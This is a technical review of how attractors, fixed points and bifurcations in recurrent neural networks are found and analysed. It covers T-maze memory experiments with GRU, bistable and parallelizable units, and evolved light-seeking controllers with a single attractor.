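The function q is half the squared distance that the hidden state moves in one step. It is zero at every fixed point, whether stable or not, and positive everywhere else. Gradient descent on q therefore moves towards saddles as readily as towards attractors. Sussillo and Barak introduced the method for trained networks in continuous time, where q is half the squared speed.

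The search starts from many states, because each minimisation ends at a single point. Researchers usually take states that the network visits while performing its task, because, as *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) explains, these are related to what the network does. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 such states. The search also needs a suitable observation as input. Both studies set the input to zero, which suits a network that mostly integrates occasional words. But an agent receives an observation at every step, so its fixed points at zero input may have little to do with its behaviour.

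Many runs then end at nearly the same place, and the analyst merges solutions that are closer together than some small distance. What remains is a mixture of fixed points and slow points, at which q has a minimum but is not zero. The gradient explains why slow points exist:

∇q(h) = (J − I)ᵀ(f(h, ō) − h),

where J is the Jacobian at h and I is the identity matrix. The gradient vanishes if the state does not move. It can also vanish at a moving state, but only if J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. A fold leaves behind such a point. In the example neuron at u = 0.54, q has a local minimum of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ at x = −0.711, close to where the two fixed points merged.

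With a cut-off of 10⁻⁵ for q, an analyst would count this slow point as a fixed point and might call the neuron bistable, although it has only one attractor. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a point only if its squared one-step movement is below 10⁻¹⁰, which would exclude this slow point. Slow points are still worth recording separately, because a network can stay near one for longer than an episode lasts.

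The last step is to count the unstable directions at each fixed point, which are the Jacobian's eigenvalues with magnitude above 1. An attractor has none, and a saddle that can separate two basins has one. The count is unreliable when eigenvalues are very close to 1. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) trained a 100-dimensional network to remember three binary values and found eight fixed points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. At an eigenvalue of 0.975, a deviation takes about 27 steps to halve, and at 1.025 it slowly grows. Small numerical errors can therefore change whether such a point is classified as an attractor.

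### The three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak demonstrated the method on an artificial memory task. The network has three inputs, which are zero except for brief pulses of +1 or −1, and three outputs. Each output must give the sign of the latest pulse on its corresponding input. The network therefore has to store one of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs while its inputs are zero.

They trained a network of 1,000 units, ran it through all the transitions between the memory states, and started the minimisation of q from 600 of the states it visited. The search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory state. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and trajectories started close to them ended at memory states.

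To test whether the saddles govern switching, they took the transition that flips the first bit from −1 to +1 and increased the pulse in small steps from 0 to its normal size of 1. Larger pulses brought the trajectory closer to a saddle before it returned to the old memory. Beyond a certain pulse size, it continued to the new one. This is direct evidence of a basin boundary, because the final state differed between runs even though the input after the pulse was the same. The same procedure works for a trained agent if the experimenter can control the size of the disturbance.

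The training did not prescribe any of these fixed points. Some pairs of memory states had more than one saddle between them, so a pair of attractors need not have a single threshold. The pulse size needed to switch the network from one state to the other can depend on the pulse's direction.

### Why the search can never prove completeness

Smith and colleagues say that the method is not guaranteed to succeed. If one minimisation in a thousand leads to a given fixed point, 600 random starts have a 55% chance of missing it. Adding starts helps only if they come from the right part of the state space. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* used six starts for each rhythm, all very close to the average activity during that rhythm. This is a reasonable way to find the fixed point around which the network oscillates, but it does not survey the network's attractors.

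The three-bit network shows that a successful search can still miss many fixed points. In a continuous-time network with bounded units such as tanh, if no eigenvalue lies exactly on the stability border, the Poincaré–Hopf theorem from topology implies that fixed points with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. Three independent bistable units, for example, have 27 fixed points, 14 even and 13 odd. Sussillo and Barak's list contains 10 even ones (the eight memories and the two with four unstable directions) and 16 odd ones, so at least seven fixed points are missing. The missing points need not be attractors, and their absence does not undermine the account of how the memory works, but the theorem does not rule out further attractors.

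A search that starts from visited states can miss attractors that the agent never reaches in normal operation. These attractors matter for studying rare failures because an unusual disturbance might push the agent into one. The two-neuron robot controller had such an attractor, the two-step cycle in which both wheels reverse at every step.

A search for fixed points would have missed that orbit for another reason: the state moves at every step of a cycle, so q is never zero on it. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network to produce sine waves of 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. For each input, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions. The eigenvalues there matched the frequency well, but they found the oscillation itself by simulating the network. Replacing f with f applied p times makes it possible to search for cycles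 of p steps, but each p needs a separate search, and none of these searches will find a quasi-periodic attractor.

### What a low-dimensional picture hides

A plot of the two or three directions with the most variance can place a state on the wrong side of a basin boundary. In the two-neuron decision network, the boundary is slanted, so it depends on both h₁ and h₂. A plot of h₁ alone would show the stable states at 0 and 3.83 and the saddle at 2, which would suggest a threshold at 2. But the network goes to the stable state at h₁ = 3.83 from (2, 0.5) and to the one at h₁ = 0 from (2, 1.5). In a 250-neuron network, a plot of two directions omits 248 others that can have this effect.

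The plot may also omit the direction in which a disturbance acts. In the three-bit network, the input pulses lie outside the three main directions of activity, so Sussillo and Barak had to use the input direction as one of the axes to show how a pulse carries the state past the saddle.

In some plots, part of the visible pattern also comes from the plotting method. Kononov and colleagues compress the 250-dimensional activity to three numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code. In the resulting plots, stimuli lie along a smooth surface, ordered by coherence. However, the training objective included a term that rewards correlation between the first two numbers and the two coherences. This is a sensible way to make plots from different stages of training comparable, but it is also partly responsible for the ordering. Claims about stability, distance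 or basins need calculations in the full state space.

### When an attractor reaches a border

Each combination of silent and active neurons, as in the table above, defines a region of a ReLU network's state space within which the update is linear. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ regions, about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ for 250 neurons. The Jacobian is constant inside a region, so as the input shifts a fixed point, its eigenvalues cannot change until the point reaches the region's border.

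In a sweep of the two-neuron decision network, the network starts at rest at (0, 2.86) and A1 rises slowly from zero while A2 stays at zero. The stable state moves down the h₂ axis while the saddle approaches from the side. At A1 = 0.67 they meet at (0, 0.67) and both disappear, and the network moves to the other stable state, which is by then at (1.22, 0). Until the collision, the stable state's eigenvalues stay at 0.52 and 0, and the saddle's at 1.09 and 0.20. Recovery from a small disturbance is therefore as fast just before the collision as at the start, although the size of disturbance that the stable state can withstand shrinks to zero. In a smooth network, recovery would become slower as the fold approached, which would give advance warning of the switch.

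A border collision can also create several attractors at once. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) describe examples in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, using a two-dimensional map with a single border to which certain two-unit networks reduce. If z₁ is positive, the update is

z₁ → −1.8z₁ + 0.9z₂ + b,  z₂ → −1.54z₁ + 0.3z₂,

and if z₁ is negative, it is

z₁ → 0.06z₁ + 0.9z₂ + b,  z₂ → −0.6z₁ + 0.3z₂.

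The constant b stands in for the frozen observation. When b is below zero, there is a stable fixed point with negative z₁. This fixed point reaches the border at b = 0, and when b is above zero, a stable fixed point coexists with a stable 3-cycle. At b = 0.5, the fixed point is at (0.10, −0.23), and the cycle runs through (0.45, 0.06), (−0.26, −0.67) and (−0.12, −0.05). The stable states' eigenvalues have magnitudes of 0.75 before b passes zero and 0.92 and 0.51 afterward, so none comes close to crossing 1.

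At b = 0.5, a shift of 0.29 takes the state from the fixed point to the nearest point of the cycle, so a disturbance of that size is enough to switch the system. All distances in this map are proportional to b, so at b = 0.005 a shift of 0.003 is enough. Just after the collision, the two regimes are therefore so close that slight noise can determine which one the system enters. As b grows, they separate into clearly different behaviours. A frozen-input sweep that follows only one trajectory would find only one of them.

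### Solving for cycles region by region

Trying every region works for two neurons but soon becomes impossible, because a cycle of k steps in a network with M units has about 2^(Mk) possible sequences of regions. Eisenmann and colleagues developed SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points) to avoid this exhaustive search. It picks a region at random for each of the k points and solves the resulting linear equations. If every solved point lies in its chosen region, the cycle is genuine, and SCYFI records it if it is new. If any point lies elsewhere, the solution is what they call a virtual cycle, and SCYFI next tries the regions where the virtual points actually lie. After a set number of failures, it starts again at random.

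In the two-neuron decision network, guessing that both neurons are silent leads to a solution in which both have positive inputs, so the next guess is that both are active, which gives the saddle. The other two guesses give the stable states immediately. Unlike the minimisation of q, the procedure yields exact solutions, so it needs no cut-off and does not return slow points that could be mistaken for fixed points. It also finds unstable cycles, which simulation would miss.

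SCYFI is much faster than an exhaustive search in the cases Eisenmann and colleagues tested. In two-dimensional networks, the number of guesses needed to find at least one k-cycle grew linearly with k, whereas it grows exponentially for an exhaustive search. To test larger networks, they constructed systems with a known fixed point and counted the guesses needed to find it. With small weights, the count grew only as the logarithm of the logarithm of M. With weights typical of trained networks, it grew roughly as M². These counts are for finding one fixed point or cycle. The number of guesses needed to find all of them is unknown, because nobody has a complete list for a large network to compare with.

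SCYFI guarantees only that, with enough random starts, it will almost certainly have begun in every region at least once. A 99% chance of starting in a given region requires about 4,700 starts for 10 units, 4.8 million for 20 and 8 × 10⁷⁵ for 250. A SCYFI search can therefore prove that a network is multistable by finding two attractors, but in practice it cannot prove that a large network is monostable. It also cannot find quasi-periodic attractors. In the networks of Kononov and colleagues, it would find the unstable fixed points inside these attractors.

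Finding every fixed point is practical for ReLU networks whose recurrent weight matrix has a low rank R, which confines the activity to R dimensions. For R = 2 the activity lies in a plane, and each neuron's border cuts the plane along a line. The lines of 250 neurons divide the plane into at most 31,376 pieces, and a computer can solve the equations for each piece. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) prove that this method finds all fixed points, with computation that grows as the number of neurons to the power R. The result does not cover cycles, and it applies only to networks whose designers imposed a low rank or whose training happened to produce one.

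### Bifurcations during training

Changing a network's weights during training can cause bifurcations, just as changing a frozen observation can. Eisenmann and colleagues prove two consequences for a class of ReLU networks trained by gradient descent. When a stable fixed point or cycle undergoes a border-collision bifurcation, the gradient of the loss (the error that training reduces) goes to zero. In a different bifurcation, a stable point moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1, and the gradient becomes infinite. A training step based on such a gradient can move the weights far from their previous values.

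The first example was a network that had to reproduce a 16-step cycle while only two of its parameters could change. SCYFI's bifurcation curves coincided with cliffs in the loss, and the loss jumped whenever training crossed one of the curves. A larger network, with about a million linear regions, learned the electrical activity of a rodent cortical neuron. Once it was well trained, a stable 39-step cycle reproduced the neuron's spiking. Just before one jump in the loss during training, the network already reproduced the recording closely. Then a stable fixed point went off to infinity, and the network lost the learned behaviour as its activity diverged.

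This may explain the decision networks' plateau at 0.5. Their accuracy rises from that level as one attractor is replaced by two, which is a bifurcation that occurs as the weights change. Kononov and colleagues show that the two events coincide but do not identify the type of bifurcation. The theorems also concern an ordinary loss function, whereas PPO estimates its gradients from rewards the agent happened to collect.

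Generalized teacher forcing can avoid some of these events during training. At each step, it replaces the hidden state with a mixture of the network's own state and a state inferred from the recorded data. If the data's share α is large enough, no eigenvalue of the mixed system can reach 1, and Eisenmann and colleagues prove that stable points then cannot escape to infinity. In a ten-unit example, α = 0.1 was enough to smooth a loss curve that had several sharp jumps. The technique needs a recording of the behaviour the network should reproduce, which an agent learning only from rewards does not have.

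## Maze agents that store a cue in separate stable states

We cannot prove that a search has found every attractor in a large network, but some tasks do not require a complete list. If an agent has to remember which of two cues it saw, we only need to know whether the hidden states that follow the two cues lead to different attractors. *On the Importance of Multistability for Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bakija, De Geeter et al., 2026) uses this distinction to explain why some agents still remember a cue after a corridor of a million steps and others forget it.

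### The corridor task

The T-maze is a corridor with a junction at the end. At the first step the agent sees a cue, −1 or +1, which indicates whether the reward lies up or down at the junction. After that it observes only zeros until it reaches the junction, where a flag switches to 1. The agent can move right, left, up or down. The correct turn earns 4 and the wrong one −0.1, so an agent that reaches the junction and guesses earns 1.95 on average.

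Frozen-input analysis is exact here because the observation in the corridor is the same at every step whatever the agent does. An agent that could influence its later observations might store the cue in its surroundings instead of its hidden state, as some agents in the next section do.

### Why a single attractor loses the cue

Let U be the network's update in the corridor, where the observation is constant and the agent always moves right. If h₀(σ) is the hidden state just after cue σ, the state T steps later is Uᵀ(h₀(σ)), meaning U applied T times. Suppose U has a single fixed point h* and every state converges to it. Then the hidden states after the two cues both approach h* as T grows. If the agent's probability of turning up depends continuously on its hidden state, that probability approaches the same value p for both cues. The agent's accuracy therefore approaches p after one cue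 and 1 − p after the other, which averages to 50%.

Bakija and colleagues express this in terms of a readout ρ, the information in the hidden state that the agent uses for its decision. For the agent to be right at every corridor length, the readout must differ between the cues and stay constant along the corridor, so ρ(U(h)) = ρ(h). Applying this repeatedly gives ρ(h) = ρ(Uᵀ(h)), which tends to ρ(h*) as T grows. The readout is therefore the same for every starting state, so the agent cannot use it to distinguish the cues.

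The last step needs a continuous readout, because orbits that converge to h* may never reach the same state. Bakija and colleagues argue that they all eventually do, and that the result therefore holds without continuity. As a counterexample, if U(h) = h/2 and the cues set h to +1 and −1, the state never changes sign. In exact arithmetic, an agent that turns up for every positive state and down for every negative one stays correct forever. An agent that always takes its most probable action can have a discontinuous readout of this kind. In practice the memory would be short, since in single-precision arithmetic the state becomes exactly zero after 150 halvings, and slight noise would erase it much sooner.

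A single limit cycle does not solve the problem either. The two cues could put the state at different points of the cycle, and this difference would last. But the state visits every point after either cue, so the agent would also need a count of the steps since the cue to tell the cues apart.

### When two basins keep it

Bakija and colleagues give conditions under which an agent whose network has two attractors remains correct at every length. Each cue must put the state into a different basin, and the state must stay there. The readout must have one value throughout the first basin and another throughout the second. If the observation is constant, the state cannot leave its basin, because every trajectory that starts in a basin stays in it.

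If the observations vary, the network needs two regions that its state cannot leave under any combination of observation and action. The example neuron from the first section has such regions as long as its input stays within the bistable range. If more than two cues require different decisions, the network needs at least one basin for each.

### What gated units can do

Bakija and colleagues tested five types of recurrent unit, including the widely used gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU mixes its old state with a candidate n:

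h(t+1) = z·h(t) + (1 − z)·n.

The update gate z and the reset gate r both lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the input and the old hidden state. The update gate determines how much of the old state remains. The candidate state is a tanh of the input and the old state, with the old state's contribution scaled by the reset gate.

At a fixed point, h = n, so z drops out of the equation. With r constant, a single GRU unit therefore has the same fixed points as the example neuron with a self-weight of r times the recurrent weight. Bakija and colleagues show that one unit has a single equilibrium when the recurrent weight is 0.5 and two stable equilibria when it is 4. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) introduced two variants that become bistable more easily. In the bistable recurrent cell (BRC), the reset gate ranges from 0 to 2 and acts directly as the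 self-weight, so a unit can have two stable states once the gate exceeds 1. The gates depend on the input and on the unit's own state, or on the states of all units in the neuromodulated version (nBRC).

Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, catalogued the behaviour of GRU networks with one or two units and no input. They replaced the stepwise update with a differential equation, in which the update gate z affects only the speed of motion. A single unit has one or two stable states, and a fold bifurcation separates the two cases. Networks with two units have up to 11 fixed points, five of them stable. Without the reset gate, they have at most four stable states. Jordan and colleagues do not know whether their catalogue is complete.

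Two units can also oscillate. In one example, the recurrent weights rotate the state by an angle α and multiply it by 3, and the reset gate halves the result. At α = 60° the only attractor is a fixed point at the origin. As α falls, the origin loses stability at about 48° in a Hopf bifurcation, and a limit cycle becomes the attractor. At still smaller angles, four fold bifurcations occur at once and leave four stable states. In another example, raising one bias from 0.051 to 0.0542 first creates a limit cycle and then makes it collide with a saddle and vanish. This collision is a homoclinic bifurcation. It doesn't change the stability of any fixed point, so it can't be detected from the eigenvalues at the fixed points.

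Not all of these results carry over to a GRU that runs in steps. With a constant z, an eigenvalue μ of the candidate's Jacobian becomes z + (1 − z)μ in the full update. This equals 1 only if μ does, so folds occur at the same weights in both versions, but oscillations can begin at different weights. In the rotation example, z is 0.5 and μ has magnitude 1.5, so the stepwise origin already loses stability at about 76°. At 60°, the differential equation settles at the origin, but the GRU never settles.

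Jordan and colleagues also trained two units to imitate systems with a continuum of stable states. The units approximated a short line of such states by moving very slowly along it, but failed to learn a ring.

### Counting the attractors that matter

To decide whether a trained network was bistable, Bakija and colleagues used the variability among attractors (VAA). Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2023), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, define it for a chosen set of N starting states and a constant input:

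VAA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/cᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the number of starting states, including state i itself, that end up at the same attractor as state i. Together, the states that share an attractor contribute 1 to the sum, so VAA is the number of attractors reached divided by N. It ranges from 1/N, when all the states reach the same attractor, to 1, when each reaches a different one. For the T-maze, Bakija and colleagues started from the two hidden states that follow the cues and held the input at the corridor observation. VAA is then 0.5 if both states reach the same attractor and 1 if they reach different ones.

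The calculation cannot run indefinitely, so it stops after a set number of steps and treats final states within a small distance of each other as identical. For the T-maze, Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) used 10,000 steps and a distance of 10⁻⁴ in their preprint. With these settings, a network whose two states start a distance of 1 apart counts as bistable if the gap shrinks by less than about 0.092% per step. At close to that rate, the gap halves every 750 steps or so, and the network would lose the cue long before a million steps.

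VAA also wrongly counts two states at different points of one limit cycle as two attractors. Lambrechts and colleagues assume that cycles do not occur. The example neuron with a self-weight of −2 has one attractor at zero input, a two-step cycle. If the cues put the neuron on opposite sides of zero, its VAA is 1, although it cannot keep the cue over a corridor of unknown length.

VAA also misses any attractors that the chosen states do not reach. In the T-maze results, "monostable" therefore means that both cues lead to the same attractor, though the network may have others.

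### Training on short and long corridors

Bakija and colleagues trained 90 networks on corridors of length 1 to 3 and another 90 on corridors of length 100, with 30 GRU, 30 BRC and 30 nBRC networks in each group. Each policy had five recurrent units followed by two small feedforward layers, and learned with PPO. The networks trained on short corridors found an optimal policy within a few training steps. Those trained on corridors of length 100 learned erratically, mainly because they rarely reached the junction. An agent moving at random needs about 19,800 steps on average to get there, compared with 12 at length 3, and each training iteration collected only 1,400 steps.

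| Unit type | Bistable after training on lengths 1–3 | Solved the task after training on length 100 | Bistable among those that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 19 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 |
| BRC | 26 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 4 |
| nBRC | 28 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 11 |

These counts come from the legend of the results figure. For training on length 100, the legend lists only 24 networks, apparently those that solved the task. For training on short corridors, the legend's counts add up to 73 bistable networks out of 90, but the text gives 57. No corrected version has appeared.

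When Bakija and colleagues tested the networks trained on short corridors in corridors of length 100, most reached the junction, and about half of these turned correctly. None of the successful networks was monostable. But at most about 45 networks can have succeeded, so at least 12 bistable networks failed by the count in the text, or at least 28 by the count in the legend. These networks may have failed because they learned a readout that was correct only for the first few steps after the cue, and not for the states near their attractors.

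The tests then continued up to a length of 10⁶. The average reward of monostable networks fell to the level of guessing, while bistable networks of all three types kept their performance. Part of this result follows from the definition of VAA, because once an agent's two states have converged, they no longer record which cue it saw. How often training on three-step corridors produced two attractors is more informative, since a fading memory would have been enough for corridors that short. De Geeter (2021), in *Using multistability to solve fading memory problems in reinforcement learning*, had already found that nBRC agents trained on a short T-maze could solve longer ones.

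Training in corridors of length 100 gave little advantage even at that length, and it produced fewer bistable networks (36 out of 90). Of the 24 networks that solved the task, eight were monostable. These eight kept the cue in a slow transient and lost it in longer corridors. The 16 bistable networks coped with longer corridors but often failed in shorter ones. Their hidden states approached the attractors slowly, so in a short corridor they had to turn while the state was still far from either attractor, in a region where their readout had never been tested during training.

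### Warming up a network

Lambrechts and colleagues had earlier tracked VAA during training. VAA and reward rose together in GRU agents learning a T-maze of length 200. In several tasks that required networks to reproduce earlier inputs, the error began to fall only when VAA began to rise. To test whether extra attractors help learning, they developed warm-up, a procedure that adjusts the weights before training to increase the number of attractors.

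VAA provides no gradient, because it changes only when two final states cross the distance limit. Warm-up therefore replaces the yes-or-no comparison with a smooth function of the distance between final states. Gradient descent then moves each layer's smoothed VAA towards 0.95, and a hundred gradient steps were enough. The time allowed for the states to converge starts short and grows to 200 steps, which keeps the gradients manageable.

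In one test, networks had to reproduce the first number of a sequence up to 600 steps later. After 50 passes through the data, the mean squared error was above 0.5 for ordinary networks and below 0.001 for warmed-up ones. A finite set of stable states can store a number only approximately, but about 50 well-placed states are enough for that accuracy.

In the T-maze, warmed-up agents learned faster than ordinary ones, and their advantage grew with corridor length. At length 200, Lambrechts and colleagues found that every warmed-up network type reached the optimal policy before any ordinary one. The exception was a network whose initial gate settings already favoured long memories, which warm-up made worse. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation because VAA changed before the agents learned the task. But warm-up also changes the recurrent weights in other ways that could affect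 learning, so the extra attractors may not account for the whole improvement.

Warm-up did not help networks classify digit images from pixels shown one at a time in shuffled order, and it made two common network types less accurate. This task requires combining many inputs, for which a gradually changing state is more useful than a few fixed ones. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore warmed up only half of each layer. The resulting networks were among the best on both the memory and image tasks.

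### Networks with one equilibrium per input

GRUs are slow to train on long sequences because each step has to wait for the one before it. State-space models and some simplified gated networks avoid this by making the new state a linear function of the old one, which allows a computer to process many steps in parallel. For a given observation, the update is

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + b,

where A and b depend on the observation but not on h. A fixed point satisfies (I − A)h = b. This equation has exactly one solution unless A has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. If all eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, every state converges to that solution and the network forgets the cue. Stacking layers does not change this, because once the first layer has settled, the second receives a constant input and settles too.

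The argument fails if an eigenvalue is exactly 1. If b has no component in the corresponding direction, every position along it is a fixed point, and the network can store the cue there permanently. None of these positions is an attractor, but the readout still meets Bakija and colleagues' condition, so multistability is not strictly necessary. But the memory is fragile. Nothing corrects errors, so random errors of 0.001 per step add up to about 1 after a million steps. If the eigenvalue is 0.9999, only 37% of the stored difference remains after 10,000 steps. If b has a component in that direction, the state drifts without limit.

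An eigenvalue of −1, or a complex pair of magnitude 1, leaves a single fixed point, but the state never approaches it. In the simplest case, the state circles the fixed point at a constant distance, and that distance could encode the cue. A single equilibrium per input therefore doesn't prove that the network forgets the cue. The state must also converge to that equilibrium, which Bakija and colleagues ensure by requiring all eigenvalues to lie inside the unit circle.

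The minGRU is a simplified GRU whose update gate z and candidate n depend only on the observation. Its fixed point is h = n, and the difference between two states is multiplied by z at every step. *Parallelizable memory recurrent units* (De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues, 2026) states that the gate must never close completely for the states to converge. If z is exactly 1, the unit copies its old state, so every state is a fixed point. The sigmoid that computes z never reaches 1 in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it rounds to 1 once its input exceeds about 17. A minGRU could therefore keep a cue permanently on a real computer. Keeping half of the difference for a million steps would take a gate input of about 14.

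The trained minGRUs did not learn this solution. All 30 learned the short corridors but lost the cue in long ones. Seven of those trained on length 100 solved the task at that length but failed on longer corridors. A deeper version with four layers of 128 units did slightly better, but its memory also faded. These limits apply to networks in open loop, but agents built on Mamba, a state-space model, can still settle into cycles together with their environment.

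### A gate that closes completely

De Geeter and colleagues designed the bistable memory recurrent unit (BMRU) to combine parallel training with permanent memory. They started from a neuron with hysteresis, much like the example neuron, and assumed that it settles completely between one observation and the next. Only its stable states then matter, and they approximated these by two constants, −α and +α. The resulting update is

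h(t+1) = α·sign(n) if |n| ≥ β, and h(t+1) = h(t) otherwise.

The unit computes the candidate n and the threshold β from the current observation, so neither depends on the hidden state. A strong candidate sets the memory, and a weak one leaves it unchanged. Because the step functions in this rule have no useful gradient, training uses the derivative of a smooth curve instead.

In this form, −α and +α are not strictly attractors. If the state were moved to 0.5α while |n| was below β, it would stay there because the unit copies its previous state. An earlier step in the derivation takes the sign of h + n/β, which would restore the state to −α or +α. De Geeter and colleagues dropped this correction because a unit that starts at −α or +α can never reach any other value. The BMRU therefore differs from the minGRU mainly in that its gate can close completely. The eigenvalue test is of little use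 here because the derivative with respect to the old state is 1 when the unit keeps its memory and 0 when it overwrites it.

All 30 BMRU networks trained on short T-mazes solved every length that Bakija and colleagues tested. Only seven of the 30 trained on length 100 learned the task, but those seven also solved mazes with shorter corridors, because a BMRU's state does not approach an attractor slowly.

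Bakija and colleagues did not measure how large a disturbance would make an agent forget, but for a BMRU this follows from the equation. A unit switches only if the observation produces a candidate of the opposite sign with magnitude at least β. De Geeter and colleagues tested networks that had to retain a number through up to 100,000 steps of noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 did no harm, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 sometimes overwrote the memory. Even rare overwrites add up in a long episode, so a memory with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being overwritten at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

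### The lookup-table maze

Bakija and colleagues also built a task in which the agent has to keep some information throughout an episode and update other information often. The LookupTreeMaze joins several T-mazes in a row. At the start of the episode, the agent sees a table of up and down directions. At the start of each maze, it sees an index into this table, and at the next junction it must turn in the direction stored under that index. The agents had 128 recurrent units. They trained on 1 to 20 mazes of length 1 to 3 and were then tested on up to 10,000 mazes in a row.

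The VAA calculation uses the states that follow every possible table. A table with k entries has 2ᵏ − 2 versions, because the task excludes the two tables whose entries all give the same direction. The GRU, BRC and nBRC agents all performed reasonably well on 10 mazes. With more mazes their reward declined, most of all in agents with a low VAA. Reward also declined in agents with a high VAA, so keeping the tables in separate stable states was not enough to maintain performance.

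The minGRU earned much more reward than the BMRU for up to 100 mazes, but by 10,000 it did no better than guessing. The BMRU stayed above the level of guessing even in the longest tests. A mixed layer with 64 units of each type performed well on short sequences and far better than either type alone on long ones. Some of the mixed agents remained almost optimal for 10,000 mazes.

De Geeter and colleagues had found a similar benefit in the image task when they combined BMRUs with linear recurrent units (LRUs), a type of state-space model, and added 1,216 black pixels after each image. In networks with two recurrent blocks, the extra pixels reduced accuracy from 96% to 55% for LRUs alone, from 90% to 83% for BMRUs alone, and from 95% to 87% for the mixture.

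Bakija and colleagues conclude that the lookup task requires both stable states and transients. The agents did learn to use both, but the table and the current index have a finite number of combinations, so a network with enough stable states and suitable transitions between them could store the table and index without transients.

The BMRU's low reward may instead result from the way the maze presents its indices. In the task's formal definition, an index of 0 looks the same as no index, so the agent can recognize it only by remembering that it has just passed a junction. A BMRU unit either keeps or overwrites its value depending on the current observation. If the unit clears the old index at the junction, the index is lost before the agent turns; otherwise it remains in the next maze. A minGRU unit can let the old index fade gradually, which helps to distinguish it from a new one. If the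 agents received exactly these observations and not their own previous actions, a single layer of BMRUs could not solve the task perfectly but could still handle the nonzero indices, which fits the stable but mediocre reward.

Training difficulties may also have contributed. When a BMRU overwrites its state, the derivative with respect to the old state is 0, so no learning signal reaches earlier steps. Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues identify this as a main reason BMRUs do poorly on complex tasks in *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs*. Their cumulative memory recurrent unit (CMRU) lets the signal through during updates while keeping the permanent memory. At small sizes, it matched LRUs and minGRUs on standard benchmarks. Testing it on the lookup-table maze would help show whether the BMRU agents lacked transients or were simply hard to train.

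## Controllers that switch behaviour with only one attractor

The T-maze agents needed two attractors because nothing they observed in the corridor indicated what the cue had been. In most tasks, an agent's actions change what it observes, and these observations can sustain a behaviour that the network alone would not. An agent can therefore have distinct, lasting modes of behaviour even though its network has only one attractor. Buckley, Fine and colleagues (2008) evolved such agents in *Monostable controllers for adaptive behaviour*.

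### A light sensor that changes sides

The task is to drive towards a light on an open plane. The simulated agent is a disc with one light sensor and two motors that can only drive it forward. Each trial lasts 40 to 60 time units and begins with the light at a new random place, 10 to 15 body radii away. At the start of some trials, the sensor moves from the front of the body to the back or vice versa, and the agent gets no signal that this has happened. Because the body blocks the sensor's view, a front sensor detects the light only when it is ahead and a rear sensor only when it is behind. Driving straight on while the sensor detects light therefore moves the agent towards the light with a front sensor and away from it with a rear one.

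The controllers are continuous-time networks of four neurons. The activation yᵢ of neuron i follows

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ ωⱼᵢ tanh(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ,

where τᵢ is the neuron's time constant, ωⱼᵢ the weight from neuron j, θⱼ a bias and Iᵢ the sensor input, which reaches only the first neuron. Buckley and colleagues drew the time constants from a range of 1 to about 148, so a slow neuron can carry a trace of the past across several trials.

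A genetic algorithm scored each controller by the agent's distance from the light during the last 25 time units of each trial. The score excluded the first trial after a sensor change, which gave the agent time to adapt. The task became harder in four phases, from a fixed front sensor to three unannounced sensor changes within 16 trials. Feedforward networks never got past the first phase in 70 runs, so the task is at least very hard without an internal state.

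Of 50 runs with unrestricted recurrent networks, three produced an agent that completed the final phase. Buckley and colleagues removed the sensor input, ran each of these three networks from 50 random starting states, and found two fixed-point attractors in each. When they cut the input during a trial, the state settled at one attractor if the sensor was at the front and at the other if it was at the back, so in these agents each mode of behaviour does correspond to an attractor. But the attractors alone may not explain the switching. In *Adapting to your body*, an earlier study of this kind of task, Fine, Di Paolo and Izquierdo (2007) could begin to explain the transitions between modes only by including variables from the environment.

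### Forcing a single attractor

To find out whether the task requires two attractors, Buckley and colleagues biased evolution towards networks with only one. They set all biases θ to zero, which makes y = 0 a fixed point when there is no input, and rejected every mutation that made this point unstable. In continuous time, a fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of its Jacobian have negative real parts. The Jacobian at y = 0 is the weight matrix minus the identity, with each row divided by the receiving neuron's time constant.

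This constraint is necessary for a single global attractor but not sufficient. In one two-neuron counterexample, the time constants are 10 and 1, the first neuron excites itself and the second with weight 3, and the second inhibits the first with weight −1. The eigenvalues at the origin are −0.16 and −0.64, so the network satisfies the constraint, but it has two more stable fixed points at ±(1.87, 2.86). Buckley and colleagues therefore still had to test each successful network for other attractors.

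Two of the 50 constrained runs succeeded, compared with three of the unrestricted runs. These are too few successes to tell which kind evolves more easily. Each successful constrained network settled at a single fixed point from every starting state tested. Each also had only one stable fixed point under constant inputs across the range the agent experienced.

Networks of ten neurons succeeded more often. The percentages that Buckley and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

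| Type of network | Successful runs out of 50 | Used only one basin during the task | Of these, had only one attractor without input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Zero biases | 22 | 12 | 1 |
| Zero biases and stable zero state | 30 | 27 | 24 |

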